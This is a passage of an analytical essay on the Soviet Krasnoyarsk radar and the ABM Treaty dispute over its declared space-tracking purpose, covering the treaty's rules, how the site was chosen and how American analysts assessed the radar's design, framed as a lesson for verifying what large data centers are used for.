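# The Krasnoyarsk radar dispute and what it implies for judging the declared purpose of large data centers

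## The 1972 treaty's rules on radars and its commission for complaints

The Krasnoyarsk radar was a large Soviet radar station in central Siberia, near the town of Yeniseysk. An American spy satellite detected it in July 1983. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reports that Soviet crews had been working on it for several years by then. The United States complained that it was an early-warning radar, a station for detecting incoming missiles, and that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 (the ABM Treaty) did not allow one so far from the Soviet border. The Soviet government answered that the station would track satellites and other objects in space, a use for which the treaty allowed large radars anywhere, and it kept to that answer for six years. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and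 demolition followed. The two governments had always agreed on where the station was but disagreed about its purpose. Governments that agreed to limit some kinds of work in large data centers could have a similar dispute, since one building can be used for both permitted and forbidden work.

### What a large phased-array radar can do

A radar sends out pulses of radio waves and picks up the echoes. The delay of an echo gives the object's distance, and the direction of the beam gives its bearing. Older radars aim the beam by turning the antenna. A phased-array radar has a fixed flat face covered with small antennas, often thousands of them, that all transmit the same wave. A computer steers the beam by shifting each antenna's wave slightly ahead of or behind its neighbor's. The waves arrive in step in one direction, where they add up to a strong beam, and largely cancel in most others. Pointing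 the beam at an angle θ from straight ahead requires a phase difference between neighbors of 2πd sin θ / λ, where d is the distance between antennas and λ is the wavelength. If the antennas are half a wavelength apart, a difference of a quarter of a cycle swings the beam by thirty degrees.

A phased-array radar steers its beam electronically, without moving the antenna. The beam can therefore jump across the sky in a tiny fraction of a second, and one radar can search for new objects while it follows many others. The Department of State (1972), in the letter that submitted the treaty to President Nixon, called this electronic scanning "a capability especially useful for ABM purposes".

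The search range of such a radar depends mainly on the mean power it emits, in watts, and the area of its antenna, in square meters. The treaty's negotiators called the product of the two, also known as the power-aperture product, the radar's "potential". A radar with a 100-square-meter antenna and a mean power of 30 kilowatts has a potential of three million watt-square meters. For a radar that must cover a given stretch of sky in a given time, range grows only with the fourth root of the potential, so doubling the range takes sixteen times the potential. That is one reason these stations are the size of large buildings.

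Early warning means finding missile warheads as they rise over the horizon, thousands of kilometers away, and estimating how many there are and roughly where they will land. Fairly coarse tracks are enough, because the purpose is to give leaders some minutes to respond. Battle management needs more precise tracks, because the radar has to follow each warhead closely enough to direct an interceptor missile at it. In the American Safeguard system of the 1970s, computers built into the phased-array radars selected and tracked incoming targets and guided the interceptors, according to the article *Ballistic-Missile Defense*. The Soviet defense of Moscow split the work between stations. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a ring of radars on the edge of the country, which NATO called Hen House, gave warning and the first tracks, while two much larger installations, Dog House and Cat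 House, handled battle management.

Space tracking means following satellites and debris in orbit. It is usually less urgent, because a radar that misses a satellite on one pass can detect it on a later one.

A warhead spends most of its flight coasting through space without power, much as a satellite does, except that its path comes back down. A radar strong enough to detect one can generally detect the other, and Asia Times notes that almost every large radar of this kind can also track objects in space. In July 1970, American negotiators said the Hen House warning radars had "a significant ABM potential" because they could track warheads at great distances. A station's possible uses depend on its location, the direction its face points and its wavelength, and also on its computers and communication lines, which a satellite photograph does not show.

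### Why the treaty limited radars at all

The ABM Treaty rested on the idea that missile defenses lead to more missiles. If one country could defend itself, the other would build enough warheads to get through the defenses, and in a crisis each might be tempted to strike first. So the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stay open to retaliation. The official summary printed with the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* states that each country "leaves unchallenged the penetration capability" of the other's missiles. Each could defend two sites, the capital and one field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site, and the Soviet Union kept Moscow.

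The worry was that a government might stay within the limits for years while it assembled everything a nationwide defense needs, then leave the treaty and finish the job before the other side could respond. A hundred interceptors alone did not threaten a force of thousands of warheads. Factories can produce interceptors and launchers fairly quickly and indoors, but large radars take years to build and are built in the open. A ban on radars in the wrong places therefore provides early warning, because a government that starts building them reveals its plans long before the defense can function.

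This was still the American understanding in 1988, when Colin Powell, in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, forwarded to President Reagan a staff paper on the legal and policy experts' view of the Krasnoyarsk radar. According to the paper, all the agencies considered the ban on illegal large phased-array radars essential to the treaty, because such radars take years to build and so provide warning of a nationwide defense. Most officials also concluded that the construction already completed had used up some of that warning time, even though the radar was not yet operating. This mattered when they debated whether the radar was a material breach (a violation grave enough to let the other party suspend the treaty).

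The Department of State had read the treaty's first article similarly in 1972. Article I forbade each country to provide a "base" for a nationwide defense, and the department wrote to Nixon that this would rule out "even ABM-capable radars deployed for other purposes" if they could serve as such a base. In principle, that reading could also prohibit a radar really built for space tracking. But a single station would be a weak base for defending a continent, and the same paragraph of the letter assured the president that the treaty did not restrict space tracking as such. The later articles set firmer rules.

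### The wording

Article III banned all ABM systems and components except those it listed. Within 150 kilometers of its capital, a country could have "ABM radars within no more than six ABM radar complexes", each a circle at most three kilometers across. The article did not limit the number or power of the radars inside those circles. In the area allowed around a field of missile silos, radars could stand anywhere, but only two could be large phased arrays, with up to eighteen smaller ones. Krasnoyarsk is more than 3,000 kilometers east of Moscow, so Article III could not have allowed a radar there that was built to direct interceptors.

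Article VI(b) governed warning radars. Each party undertook "not to deploy in the future radars for early warning" of a strategic missile strike "except at locations along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". The words "in the future" exempted existing stations. The Department of State explained that the two conditions were meant to minimize the chance that warning radars could help defend points in the interior. A radar on the border that faces outward covers a warhead on its approach but loses it as it passes overhead, toward the cities and silos that a defense would protect. If the same radar were deep inside the country and faced an approach route that crosses national territory, its beam would cover places where interceptors might stand.

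Both of these articles apply to radars of a named kind, so a country could have evaded them by building a powerful phased array and calling it an air-defense or air traffic control radar. To prevent this, the heads of the two delegations initialed a side document on the day the treaty was signed, May 26, 1972. The *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) includes the rule as Agreed Statement F, in which the parties agreed "not to deploy phased-array radars having a potential" (the product of power and area) "exceeding three million". The rule exempted radars provided for in Articles III, IV (on test ranges) and VI, as well as radars "for the purposes of tracking objects in outer space" and radars that a country used to check the other side's compliance.

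The cap of three million came from the Missile Site Radar, the smaller of two large phased arrays that the United States was building near Grand Forks, North Dakota, for its Safeguard missile defense. Agreed Statement B fixed that radar's potential at three million "for purposes of the Treaty". The Department of State explained the cap by saying that a phased array above a certain potential has "an inherent capacity for ABM use" whatever its owner deploys it for.

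Taken together, the provisions sorted large phased-array radars as follows.

| Use of a phased-array radar above three million | Where a country could put it | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Directing interceptors | Inside a permitted defense area, or at an agreed test range | Articles III and IV |
| Early warning | On the periphery, facing outward | Article VI(b) |
| Tracking objects in space | Anywhere in the country | Agreed Statement F |
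| Verifying the other side's compliance | Anywhere in the country | Agreed Statement F |
| Air defense, air traffic control, other uses | Nowhere | Agreed Statement F |

The cap limits a radar's capability, which an analyst can estimate by multiplying the antenna's area, judged from a photograph, by its power, judged from its emissions once it has any. The exceptions depend on what the radar is for, which can't be measured in the same way. Two stations could have identical equipment at the same inland site, and one could be lawful and the other unlawful.

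The space-tracking exception lifts only the cap in Agreed Statement F and does not amend Article VI(b). On the natural reading, a warning radar that also tracked satellites would still be a radar for early warning, so the rule about the periphery would still apply to it. To defend an inland station, Moscow therefore had to maintain that the station was not for early warning at all, or at least that warning was incidental, because showing that the radar could track satellites was not enough. The negotiators left no guidance on whether a radar with two uses should be judged by its main use or by any of its uses.

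The rules also left some doubt about when a radar counted as deployed. Article II counts the components of an ABM system as such even while they are "under construction", but Article VI(b) and Agreed Statement F use only the verb "deploy". Although a rule meant to ensure advance notice would have made little sense if it took effect only on completion, those two provisions do not specify whether a half-built station is a deployed one.

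Article XII required each party to "use national technical means of verification at its disposal", a phrase that The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* calls a euphemism for reconnaissance satellites. Each also undertook "not to interfere with the national technical means of verification of the other Party", which, as the Department of State pointed out, protected satellites in orbit. The third paragraph barred "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification", though neither country had to change its existing construction practices. The article gave neither country the right to enter the other's sites. Satellite photographs were adequate for checking the rules on location, since they show where a radar is and which way it faces. But the exceptions in Agreed Statement F depended on a radar's purpose, which each country had to infer from what it could observe from above.

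### The origin of the space-tracking exception

It is not clear from the published record which delegation asked for the exception. Agreed Statement F is a joint text, and the Department of State's explanation of it attributes both the cap and its exceptions to "the Parties". There is better evidence of an American interest than of a Soviet one. Directly after describing the cap in its letter to Nixon, the department assured him that it would not affect any non-ABM radars that the United States then planned. The letter names no site, but the most likely candidate is a large phased array on Shemya, an island at the western end of the Aleutian chain. The United States began work on it the following year, and its uses included verification and space tracking. So the United States wanted to be able to build large radars outside the defense sites, and the two exceptions allowed this. The Soviet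 Union may well have wanted the same, since it too had satellites to track, but the American documents of 1972 do not record its motives.

The agreed statements, common understandings and American unilateral statements of 1972 include no test for telling a space-tracking radar from another kind. The omission is striking because the American delegation did supply a test for a different vague phrase. The treaty forbade countries to test ordinary air-defense equipment "in an ABM mode", and on April 7, 1972 the Americans told the Soviet delegation how they would interpret those words. A launcher would count as tested in that mode if it launched an ABM interceptor. A missile would count if, for example, it flew against a target with the trajectory of a strategic ballistic missile. A radar would count if it took measurements on such a target, launched for the purpose, during the target's reentry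 into the atmosphere, or if it took measurements alongside a test of ABM equipment at the same range.

The other side has some chance of observing each of these events. The same delegation left a loophole by exempting radars for range safety and instrumentation, but it had said what would count as evidence. Nobody did this for space tracking. The negotiators could have specified a minimum upward tilt for the antenna, a band of frequencies, or advance notice of each station and its purpose. Any of these would have given a later complaint a specific standard to cite. Perhaps they saw no need, because the fear in 1972 was of radars that could guide interceptors, and a station for counting satellites must have looked harmless. A stricter text would also have bound the United States on Shemya.

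### The Standing Consultative Commission

Article XIII required the parties to promptly set up the Standing Consultative Commission, made up of American and Soviet officials. The commission would consider questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". Each party would provide, "on a voluntary basis", the information that either side thought necessary to assure confidence in compliance. The commission would also take up unintended interference with satellites, agree on procedures for dismantling forbidden systems, and consider amendments.

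The Department of State told Nixon that, in practice, one country might use the commission to raise a question based on its satellite observations, and the other could then supply information to resolve it. The two countries could also use other channels, and had to until the commission existed. Under an understanding of May 22, 1972, the delegations to the arms talks would handle any complaint while the talks were in session, and diplomats would do so at other times.

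The two governments founded the commission on December 21, 1972. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Standing Consultative Commission* (1972), each side appointed a commissioner and a deputy, with whatever staff it judged necessary. The commissioners would meet in Geneva at least twice a year, and either could call an extra session on reasonable notice. Besides the ABM Treaty, the commission covered the Interim Agreement, the companion 1972 accord that froze the number of offensive missile launchers, and a 1971 agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war.

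On May 30, 1973, the two commissioners signed the protocol of the Standing Consultative Commission (1973), which put the commission's nine short regulations into force. The commission has a US component and a Soviet component, and the two commissioners take turns presiding. Either commissioner may raise any matter within the commission's competence, with advance notice if possible. Between sessions they may write to each other or pass oral messages. They may bring in experts, form working groups, and enter the results of a discussion in a joint record "if necessary". Each side pays its own costs. The eighth regulation makes the proceedings private, and the commission may publish them only if both commissioners expressly consent.

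The regulations contain no voting rule, though one would have added little because a vote between two members could only be unanimous or tied. They also provide for no chairman from a third country, no arbiter, no fact-finder and no deadline for an answer. The accused party chose what information to supply. If the complaining party did not believe the answer, the treaty offered it little short of withdrawal. It could repeat the question at the next session or take the matter up between foreign ministers. Article XV let a country withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests.

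Privacy helped because a government could stop doing something without publicly admitting that it had done it. It also meant that legislators and allies heard of a dispute only when one of the governments chose to tell them.

For the first decade this worked tolerably well. The State Department described the early cases to the Senate in February 1978, and three of them resemble the later dispute in some way. During 1973 and 1974, American intelligence noticed that a radar belonging to the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile system, seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles on test flights, which could amount to testing in an ABM mode. The United States raised this in the commission. The Soviet Union denied any such testing and pointed out that the treaty did not limit radars for range safety or instrumentation. The tracking stopped soon afterwards. The two sides then worked out common rules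 for such cases, and the Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement* of 1978 dealt with the use of air-defense radars at test ranges.

A dispute over silos lasted longer. In 1973 the United States found the Soviet Union digging silos of an unfamiliar design at its missile fields. Silos for missiles would have broken the Interim Agreement, but Moscow said these were hardened posts from which crews would control launches. Washington kept the question open for about four years while it gathered intelligence on the sites, and closed it in 1977 once it was satisfied that the silos were for launch control. The declared purpose turned out to be true, and evidence from outside the commission settled the matter.

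The third complaint came in 1975, when the Soviet side suggested that the new American phased array on Shemya was an ABM radar in a forbidden place. The American delegation explained what the station was for, the Soviet side did not press the point, and the radar went into operation in 1977. This is the nearest precedent to Krasnoyarsk, because in both cases a country built a large phased array far outside any permitted defense site and said that its use was exempt. But Shemya is on the outer edge of American territory, where a warning radar facing outward would have been lawful anyway, so the Soviet Union had little to complain about even if it had doubted the American account.

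In the summary printed with the treaty, the American government says that whenever it raised a complaint in this period, either the Soviet activity stopped or further information "allayed U.S. concern". The government was an interested party, and its summary leaves out the complaints that Moscow brought. At the first five-year review, in the fall of 1977, both countries agreed that the treaty had operated effectively and needed no amendment. But the complaints had been easy to answer. A government gives up almost nothing by switching off a radar during missile tests, and the purpose of a launch-control silo becomes clear in time. Before 1983, neither government had asked the other to abandon a major installation that it had spent years building.

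The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argued that Moscow showed no inclination to be bound by the spirit of arms agreements as well as their letter. The SA-5 case is a partial counterexample, because the commission agreed on a meaning for a phrase that the treaty had left vague. But nobody asked the commission to define "for the purposes of tracking objects in outer space" before there was a radar in dispute.

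## 1972 to 1983: why the Soviet Union built a warning radar in central Siberia

The Soviet Union built the Krasnoyarsk radar to close the last gap in a ring of warning stations that it had been extending since the early 1960s. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new warning stations only along the country's edge, and this one was about 3,000 kilometers inland. A general who took part in the debate over the site has written that his side pointed out that it would violate the treaty, but lost the argument.

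### A ring of radars with an opening to the northeast

*History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) draws on Russian military journals, officers' memoirs and declassified American intelligence estimates. Soviet crews began building the first two stations in 1963 and 1964, at Olenegorsk near the Norwegian border and at Skrunda in Latvia. Both were Hen House radars and faced northwest. They could detect missiles coming from the United States, or from submarines in the Norwegian and North Seas, and Podvig thinks their main job was probably to alert the missile defense around Moscow.

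During the next decade the Soviet Union built more Hen House radars at Skrunda and at four other sites: Balkhash in Kazakhstan, Mishelevka near Irkutsk, Sevastopol in Crimea, and Mukachevo in western Ukraine. These extended coverage to the North Atlantic, the eastern Mediterranean, and parts of the Indian and Pacific Oceans. The last of them entered service in January 1979. Each face of a Hen House was about 200 meters long and covered only about 30 degrees of the horizon, so it took many faces to surround the country.

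In 1972, the year of the ABM Treaty, Soviet designers finished a plan to join the separate parts of missile warning into one system. Satellites would detect the flame of a missile within minutes of launch. Over-the-horizon radars, which bounce their signals off the upper atmosphere, would watch the American missile bases from Soviet soil. Ordinary radars would then track the approaching warheads more accurately than the satellites could. With all three, Soviet leaders could order a retaliatory strike before the attacking warheads landed. The designers also assigned the warning radars to track satellites, and wanted every large radar in the country to contribute.

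The radar for the next stage was the Daryal, which NATO called Pechora after the site of the first full station. Its transmitter and receiver were in separate buildings 0.5 to 1.5 kilometers apart. The transmitting face measured 30 by 40 meters and the receiving face 80 by 80 meters. A single Daryal covered about 110 degrees, nearly four times as much as one Hen House face. Engineers tested a smaller version of the receiver at Olenegorsk, apparently using the old Hen House next door as its transmitter. On April 14, 1975, the government ordered two complete stations, one at Pechora in the Russian north and one at Gabala in Azerbaijan.

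Both ran about five years late and entered service in 1984 and 1985. Colonel General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile- and space-defense forces from 1967 to 1986, blamed the delay mainly on software in his memoirs, first published in 1993 and reprinted in Поздеев (2019), *Зона ответственности* ("Zone of Responsibility"). He wrote that the design institutes never acquired enough computers of their own, so programmers spent three or four years debugging on the machines inside stations that were otherwise finished.

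Planners laid out the rest of the stations before those two were finished. A first scheme, from 1976 and 1977, would have added Daryal-type receivers or transmitters at four existing sites. Podvig's summary of it does not include Yeniseysk. In September 1979 the government approved a larger program, which called for an improved model, the Daryal-U, at Balkhash, Mishelevka and a new site near Yeniseysk, and later a further variant at Skrunda and Mukachevo. By 1983 crews were building all three Daryal-U stations.

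Yeniseysk was on the list because no other radar covered the northeast. The Daryal at Pechora faced north, and the radars at Mishelevka faced east and south. Votintsev writes that his staff expected the United States to station submarines off its west coast, armed with Trident missiles that could reach any part of the Soviet Union from there. A missile fired from those waters at a target in Siberia would approach over Alaska and the far northeast of the Soviet Union.

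Podvig estimated from satellite pictures that the Krasnoyarsk radar faced about 40 degrees east of north. A line drawn on a globe from Yeniseysk in that direction crosses roughly 4,000 kilometers of Soviet territory, including northern Yakutia and Chukotka, before the sea. It then passes over southwestern Alaska and reaches the Pacific between Hawaii and California. Article VI(b) was written to prevent this kind of view over the interior.

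### Norilsk, Yakutsk or Yeniseysk

Votintsev gives the fullest account of how the site was chosen. A research department of the Air Defense Forces' institute, under Major General Sirotinin, modeled the coverage and concluded that the station could go near Norilsk, in the far north of Siberia, or near Yakutsk, farther east. Yakutsk was ruled out because it did not have enough electricity. The managers of Norilsk's mining and smelting complex promised to help with the work, but builders would have had to bring materials and equipment by a roundabout sea route, which would have raised the cost.

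Norilsk was the better candidate under the treaty. It is a few hundred kilometers from the Arctic coast, so a radar there could reasonably be considered to be on the periphery. Yakutsk is about 800 kilometers from the nearest sea, and the United States might have questioned that site too. However, the treaty does not define "periphery," and Yakutsk is much nearer the country's edge than Yeniseysk is.

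Yeniseysk was close enough to the industrial belt of southern Siberia to use its railways and power stations. A radar there could also cover more of the border for the same money. A radar's coverage is a wedge that starts at its face and widens with distance, so a radar on the coast covers only a narrow stretch of sky close in. A 110-degree wedge that starts 3,000 kilometers inland is almost 5,000 kilometers wide when it reaches the coast. One inland station could therefore do the work of two stations nearer the border.

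Moving the radar inland reduced its warning time. Because the earth curves, a radar on the ground can't detect an object 3,000 kilometers away unless it is nearly 800 kilometers up. In a comparable case, Podvig calculated that a radar near Moscow would detect a missile from the North Atlantic two to four minutes later than the station in Latvia, when the flight to Moscow might last 17 to 22 minutes. The Soviet planners were apparently willing to give up some minutes at Yeniseysk as well.

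Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who became chief of the General Staff in January 1977, considered the site at several meetings. These must have taken place before the government approved the program in September 1979. Votintsev, who thought highly of Ogarkov's judgment, writes that he was astonished when the marshal rejected Norilsk and insisted on Yeniseysk. Colonel General Shestopalov, the deputy defense minister in charge of construction, backed Ogarkov. Votintsev does not report what either man said about money, but Shestopalov's support would make sense if the dispute was about the cost and difficulty of building in the Arctic.

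### The designation OS-3

The Air Defense Forces objected that a warning station at Yeniseysk would plainly violate the treaty. Officers of the General Staff replied that the station could be listed instead as a facility for detecting satellites, under the designation OS-3. According to Votintsev, this argument prevailed, and the defense minister, Dmitry Ustinov, then ended the discussion by announcing at a large meeting that anyone in the Air Defense Forces who spoke against Yeniseysk again would lose his job.

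The number continued an existing series. OS-1 was Mishelevka and OS-2 was Balkhash, both sites where the Soviet Union had built space-tracking radars in 1967. Sites that belonged to the warning network from the start had numbers beginning with RO. An OS number showed a site's original purpose but was little guide to its later work. By Podvig's list, Mishelevka and Balkhash each came to have three Hen House faces for missile warning next to the one for space tracking, and under the 1979 plan each was also to get a Daryal-U.

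The space-tracking label was easy to defend inside the Soviet system because every large radar was expected to help follow satellites, and Podvig is sure that the one near Yeniseysk would have done so too. The General Staff could truthfully say that the station would track objects in space, but not that this was the reason for building it. The dispute over Norilsk and Yeniseysk had been about where to put a warning radar from the beginning, and nobody in Votintsev's account proposes Yeniseysk as a good place to watch satellites.

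Podvig points out that, despite its new designation, the radar was of the same type as the warning stations at Pechora and Gabala, and he concludes that it should have counted as one of them. In his reading, the Soviet Union "hoped that it could avoid conflict with the ABM Treaty" by reclassifying it.

### How far to trust the accounts

The sources agree that the radar was built for early warning, to close the northeastern gap, and that space tracking was a cover. They also agree that the General Staff or the Defense Ministry chose the site over other candidates, but they disagree about who proposed which site.

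According to some Western accounts, the radar's manufacturers proposed Norilsk and Yakutsk, and the Defense Ministry overruled them to save money. Votintsev says the military's own institute proposed those sites. He adds that the manufacturers' ministry, the Ministry of Radio Industry, had mentioned Yeniseysk in its draft, and that his side rejected the idea at once because of the treaty. If he is right, the illegal site first appeared in the industry's draft. But he may have wanted to discredit the ministry, which he blames in much of his memoir for late deliveries, poor electronics and the removal of talented designers.

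Votintsev is nevertheless the strongest witness to the decision itself. He attended the meetings, was going to command the finished station, and names the people on the other side. But he quotes no documents, and he wrote about fourteen years after the event, when he had lost the argument and been proved right. His memory is also unreliable in places. He recalls reporting to Ustinov on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986, but Ustinov had died in December 1984. He dates a famous false alarm in the warning system to July 1983, while another officer in Pozdeev's volume dates it to the night of September 25 to 26. Ustinov's threat is therefore worth reporting, but it rests on one man's recollection.

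Podvig is more careful with dates and gives a source for most of them. He says less about the quarrel over the site and does not name Ogarkov or Ustinov in his account of it. He often cites Votintsev's memoir on the rest of the network, so agreement between the two is not always independent confirmation.

Better confirmation comes from two documents written during the dispute, which the journalist David Hoffman published or described. Hoffman (2010) reports in *The Glasnost tours* that CIA analysts concluded in June 1986 that the radar closed a warning gap and that its builders had put it near transport to save money. The agency declassified their report only in 2000, so Votintsev cannot have borrowed the explanation from it. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official, conceded in an internal memo that the radar violated the treaty. The best reason to accept the explanation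 is that the American analysts and the Soviet general both gave it.

If Votintsev's account is even roughly correct, the men who made the decision almost certainly knew they were breaking the treaty, because they had been told so explicitly. Ogarkov had also been a senior military member of the Soviet delegation to the arms talks that produced the treaty, so he would have known where it allowed warning radars. It is less clear who else knew. Votintsev mentions no diplomats, and the argument seems to have stayed within the armed forces and the radio industry. The Soviet officials who later had to defend the radar abroad may at first have heard only the General Staff's version.

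### Why take the risk?

Podvig thinks the gap "did not represent a serious problem", because the only American missiles that could exploit it were the Trident I missiles on submarines in the Pacific. These were not accurate enough to destroy hardened Soviet missile silos, so they were unlikely to be used for a surprise disarming attack. He also argues that the Soviet Union never really needed complete coverage. Its leaders needed to detect an attack large enough to threaten their ability to strike back, and such an attack would have shown up elsewhere.

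This is a judgment in hindsight, about the network Russia inherited. Officers planning in the late 1970s were looking ahead to Trident II, a more accurate missile that Votintsev mentions in his forecast. They also had little else that covered the Pacific. The first Soviet warning satellites could detect a missile only against the black of space, so they could not watch the oceans from above. The government ordered satellites that could in the same month it approved the Yeniseysk station, but the first did not fly until 1991. An over-the-horizon radar near Komsomolsk-on-Amur, in the Soviet Far East, detected launches reliably only when the upper atmosphere was calm. It was therefore reasonable to want a radar. But if the General Staff had thought the gap truly dangerous, it would have been odd to refuse the extra expense of Norilsk. Because of the refusal, the country lost the radar, and the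 direction stayed uncovered until Russia built a newer station in the same region in the 2010s.

Votintsev's account, Podvig's history and the documents Hoffman describes contain no sign that Moscow built the radar to test how much the United States would tolerate, though knowingly breaking a treaty is consistent with that motive. The officers argued about electricity, shipping and coverage, and none is on record as wanting to see what Washington would do. The station also took years to build and the warning network needed it, so it would have been a poor choice for a test.

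The evidence fits a cost-saving shortcut much better. According to Votintsev, the General Staff had the space-tracking explanation ready before the site was settled, and used it to overcome the objection that the site was illegal, which helped get the radar built. In the usual account, Moscow covered up the shortcut only years later, when the Americans complained.

The General Staff probably expected the Americans to accept its explanation of the radar's purpose. It can't have hoped to hide a building with a face 80 meters high, and according to Votintsev, American satellites followed the work almost daily. The treaty had no test that could disprove the explanation, and the Soviet side had let the American account of the Shemya radar stand, so a Soviet officer might well have expected the Americans to do the same. This is an inference, since neither Votintsev nor Podvig records anyone making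 the argument.

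## 1983 to 1987: testing the space-tracking claim against the radar's design

The National Photographic Interpretation Center, which interpreted satellite pictures for American intelligence, estimated that Soviet crews had been building the Krasnoyarsk radar for two to two and a half years when an American satellite photographed it in July 1983. The estimate appears in the center's secret report *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984). Its analysts, who named the radar after the nearby village of Abalakovo, based the estimate on how long similar stations had taken to reach the same stage.

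The United States had therefore missed about half of the construction period, although the treaty's drafters had counted on large radars being slow to build and easy to see. The first picture of the transmitter building showed antenna modules already mounted on three-quarters of its face. Cloud hid the receiver building that day, but a later pass showed about 90 percent of its frame standing.

The Los Angeles Times attributed the delay to cloudy weather and the long Arctic night. Clouds certainly interfered at least once. Darkness explains less of the delay, because the site is at 58 degrees north, well south of the Arctic Circle, and gets about six hours of daylight even on the shortest day. By the center's dating, work also continued through the summers of 1981 and 1982 without anyone in Washington noticing.

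A likelier reason is that nobody was looking there. A camera sharp enough to show antenna modules covers only a small part of a country at a time, so analysts have to choose where to point it. They had good reason to look for warning radars along the edges of the Soviet Union. A CIA imagery report on Soviet missile defenses described the existing ones as standing on the country's periphery, and the treaty required new ones to be there too. If this guess is right, the treaty's location rule made a radar in the interior harder to find.

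The radar was still far from finished, so American officials had to judge its purpose before it could operate. Work on the receiver was six to twelve months behind the pace at the earlier stations, and the center thought the exteriors of both buildings could be complete by 1986.

### What nobody disputed

Moscow replied that the station would track objects in space. The strongest argument for this claim starts with the fact that the United States and the Soviet Union both used their missile-warning radars to track satellites as well. Gelb (1985) reported in *U.S. Is Challenged on Soviet Radar* that some intelligence analysts in Washington pointed out that Pave Paws, an American warning system, also tracked satellites. The practice outlasted the Soviet Union, and Defense Intelligence Agency analysts later described a large Russian phased array near Mishelevka as designed for both missile warning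 and space surveillance.

The treaty allowed space-tracking radars anywhere, and the Soviets were building the Krasnoyarsk radar in the open. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), Soviet officials also told the Americans that the radar's purpose would become clear once it was finished. All of this was true or at least reasonable, but an early-warning radar would have fitted the description equally well.

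The radar's power could not settle the question of its purpose either. The treaty capped a phased array's potential (mean power times antenna area) at three million watt-square meters. By Podvig's figures, the transmitting face of a Daryal radar measured 30 by 40 meters, or 1,200 square meters, so a station of this type would reach the cap with a mean power of 2.5 kilowatts, about what an electric kettle uses. The Krasnoyarsk radar had its own electrical substation and a cooling plant behind each antenna, so its builders plainly intended it to emit far more.

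The transmitter building was lower than the one at Pechora, and its antenna may have been smaller. Even with half the area, five kilowatts would have been enough to reach the cap. The Federation of American Scientists, which doubted the American charge, also put the radar far above the cap. Moscow needed the exception for space tracking because the radar was so powerful. The two governments therefore assumed much the same capability and disagreed about its purpose.

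### The measurements of January 1984

The center's analysts could see the size, shape and location of the buildings and which way they faced. They compared the radar with three others of the same general design, including the stations at Gabala in Azerbaijan, which they called Lyaki, and Balkhash in Kazakhstan, which they called Sary-Shagan. All four had a transmitter building 45 meters long.

| Station | Height of transmitter (m) | Length and height of receiver (m) | Distance between the two (m) |
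|---|---|---|---|
| Pechora | 56 | 95 by 86 | 800 |
| Lyaki | 56 | 95 by 86 | 1,200 |
| Sary-Shagan | 37 | 95 by 86 | 2,700 |
| Krasnoyarsk | 37 | 95 by 86 (expected height) | 840 |

The Krasnoyarsk transmitter matched the one at Sary-Shagan, down to a 12-meter-wide extension at the back that Pechora and Lyaki lacked. The center didn't explain why the four stations fell into two pairs, but Podvig's history does. Pechora and Lyaki had the original Daryal, while Sary-Shagan and Krasnoyarsk were to have the improved Daryal-U, which the American analysts had in effect identified by its height.

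These dimensions ruled out a radar designed from scratch to track satellites. They also ruled out a copy of the four-faced pyramidal radar then being built at Pushkino, near Moscow, to guide interceptors, and made it unlikely that the station had a different purpose from other radars of the same design. Gertz (1985) noted in *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a newspaper article based on a secret 1984 American report, that Soviet officials had identified similar radars as warning stations. The radar at Pechora was still a warning station in 2026, according to the status list *Early warning*.

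But a shared design did not prove that two radars had the same purpose, because the Soviet Union had already used one type of radar for two jobs. Most Hen House radars warned of missiles, while others, at Mishelevka and Sary-Shagan, mainly tracked satellites.

The antennas faced 40 degrees east of north, across eastern Siberia, and the center observed that this filled the gap in Soviet warning coverage. The direction does not rule out space tracking, because most satellites in low orbit eventually pass over any given station as the earth turns, so a satellite radar can be useful facing almost any direction. A warning radar, however, has to face the direction missiles would come from. It would have been quite a coincidence if the designers of a space-tracking radar had chosen the one direction that no warning radar covered.

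The radar stood about 760 kilometers north of the nearest national border, so the Soviets could not defend it as a lawful warning radar, which the treaty required to be on the periphery. The distance was not evidence against their claim that it was meant to track satellites, since the treaty set no limit on how far inland a satellite radar could be. If anything, the distance supported that claim, because an inland site shortens the warning a warning radar can give but makes very little difference to a satellite radar.

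The tilt of the antennas was the best evidence in the report. Both faces leaned back 20 degrees from the vertical, so the unsteered beam would point 20 degrees above the horizon. A warning radar needs to look low because warheads first appear at the horizon. The Hen House warning radars had the same tilt and could follow warheads from the horizon up to about 65 degrees. The satellite-tracking Hen Houses had antennas at 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees, which together could follow an object across the whole sky.

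The designation OS-3 placed the Krasnoyarsk radar in a series with Mishelevka and Balkhash, the two sites with those satellite-tracking Hen Houses. If it had been the next in that series, one would expect it to have the antennas aimed higher too, but it had only the lowest. The tilt did not disprove the Soviet claim, because a 20-degree face can track satellites, and one in each set of four was already doing so. Still, anyone building a radar mainly to track satellites would have had little reason to leave out the top of the sky, where a passing satellite is closest to the station and easiest to detect.

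### What the radar could see from Yeniseysk

A right triangle gives the distance at which an object at a given altitude comes over a radar's horizon. One side is the earth's radius R, from the earth's center to the radar. The longest side is R plus the object's altitude h, and the third is the line of sight, which grazes the ground at the radar. The length of the line of sight is therefore √(2Rh + h²), or about 3,700 kilometers when R is 6,371 kilometers and h is 1,000 kilometers.

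A warhead about 1,000 kilometers up would come into the radar's view when it was above a point about 3,360 kilometers away. The Soviet coast is roughly 4,000 kilometers away in the direction the radar faced, so the warhead would already have crossed it. To be visible while directly above the coast, it would have to be about 1,500 kilometers up. The station was therefore a poor source of early warning.

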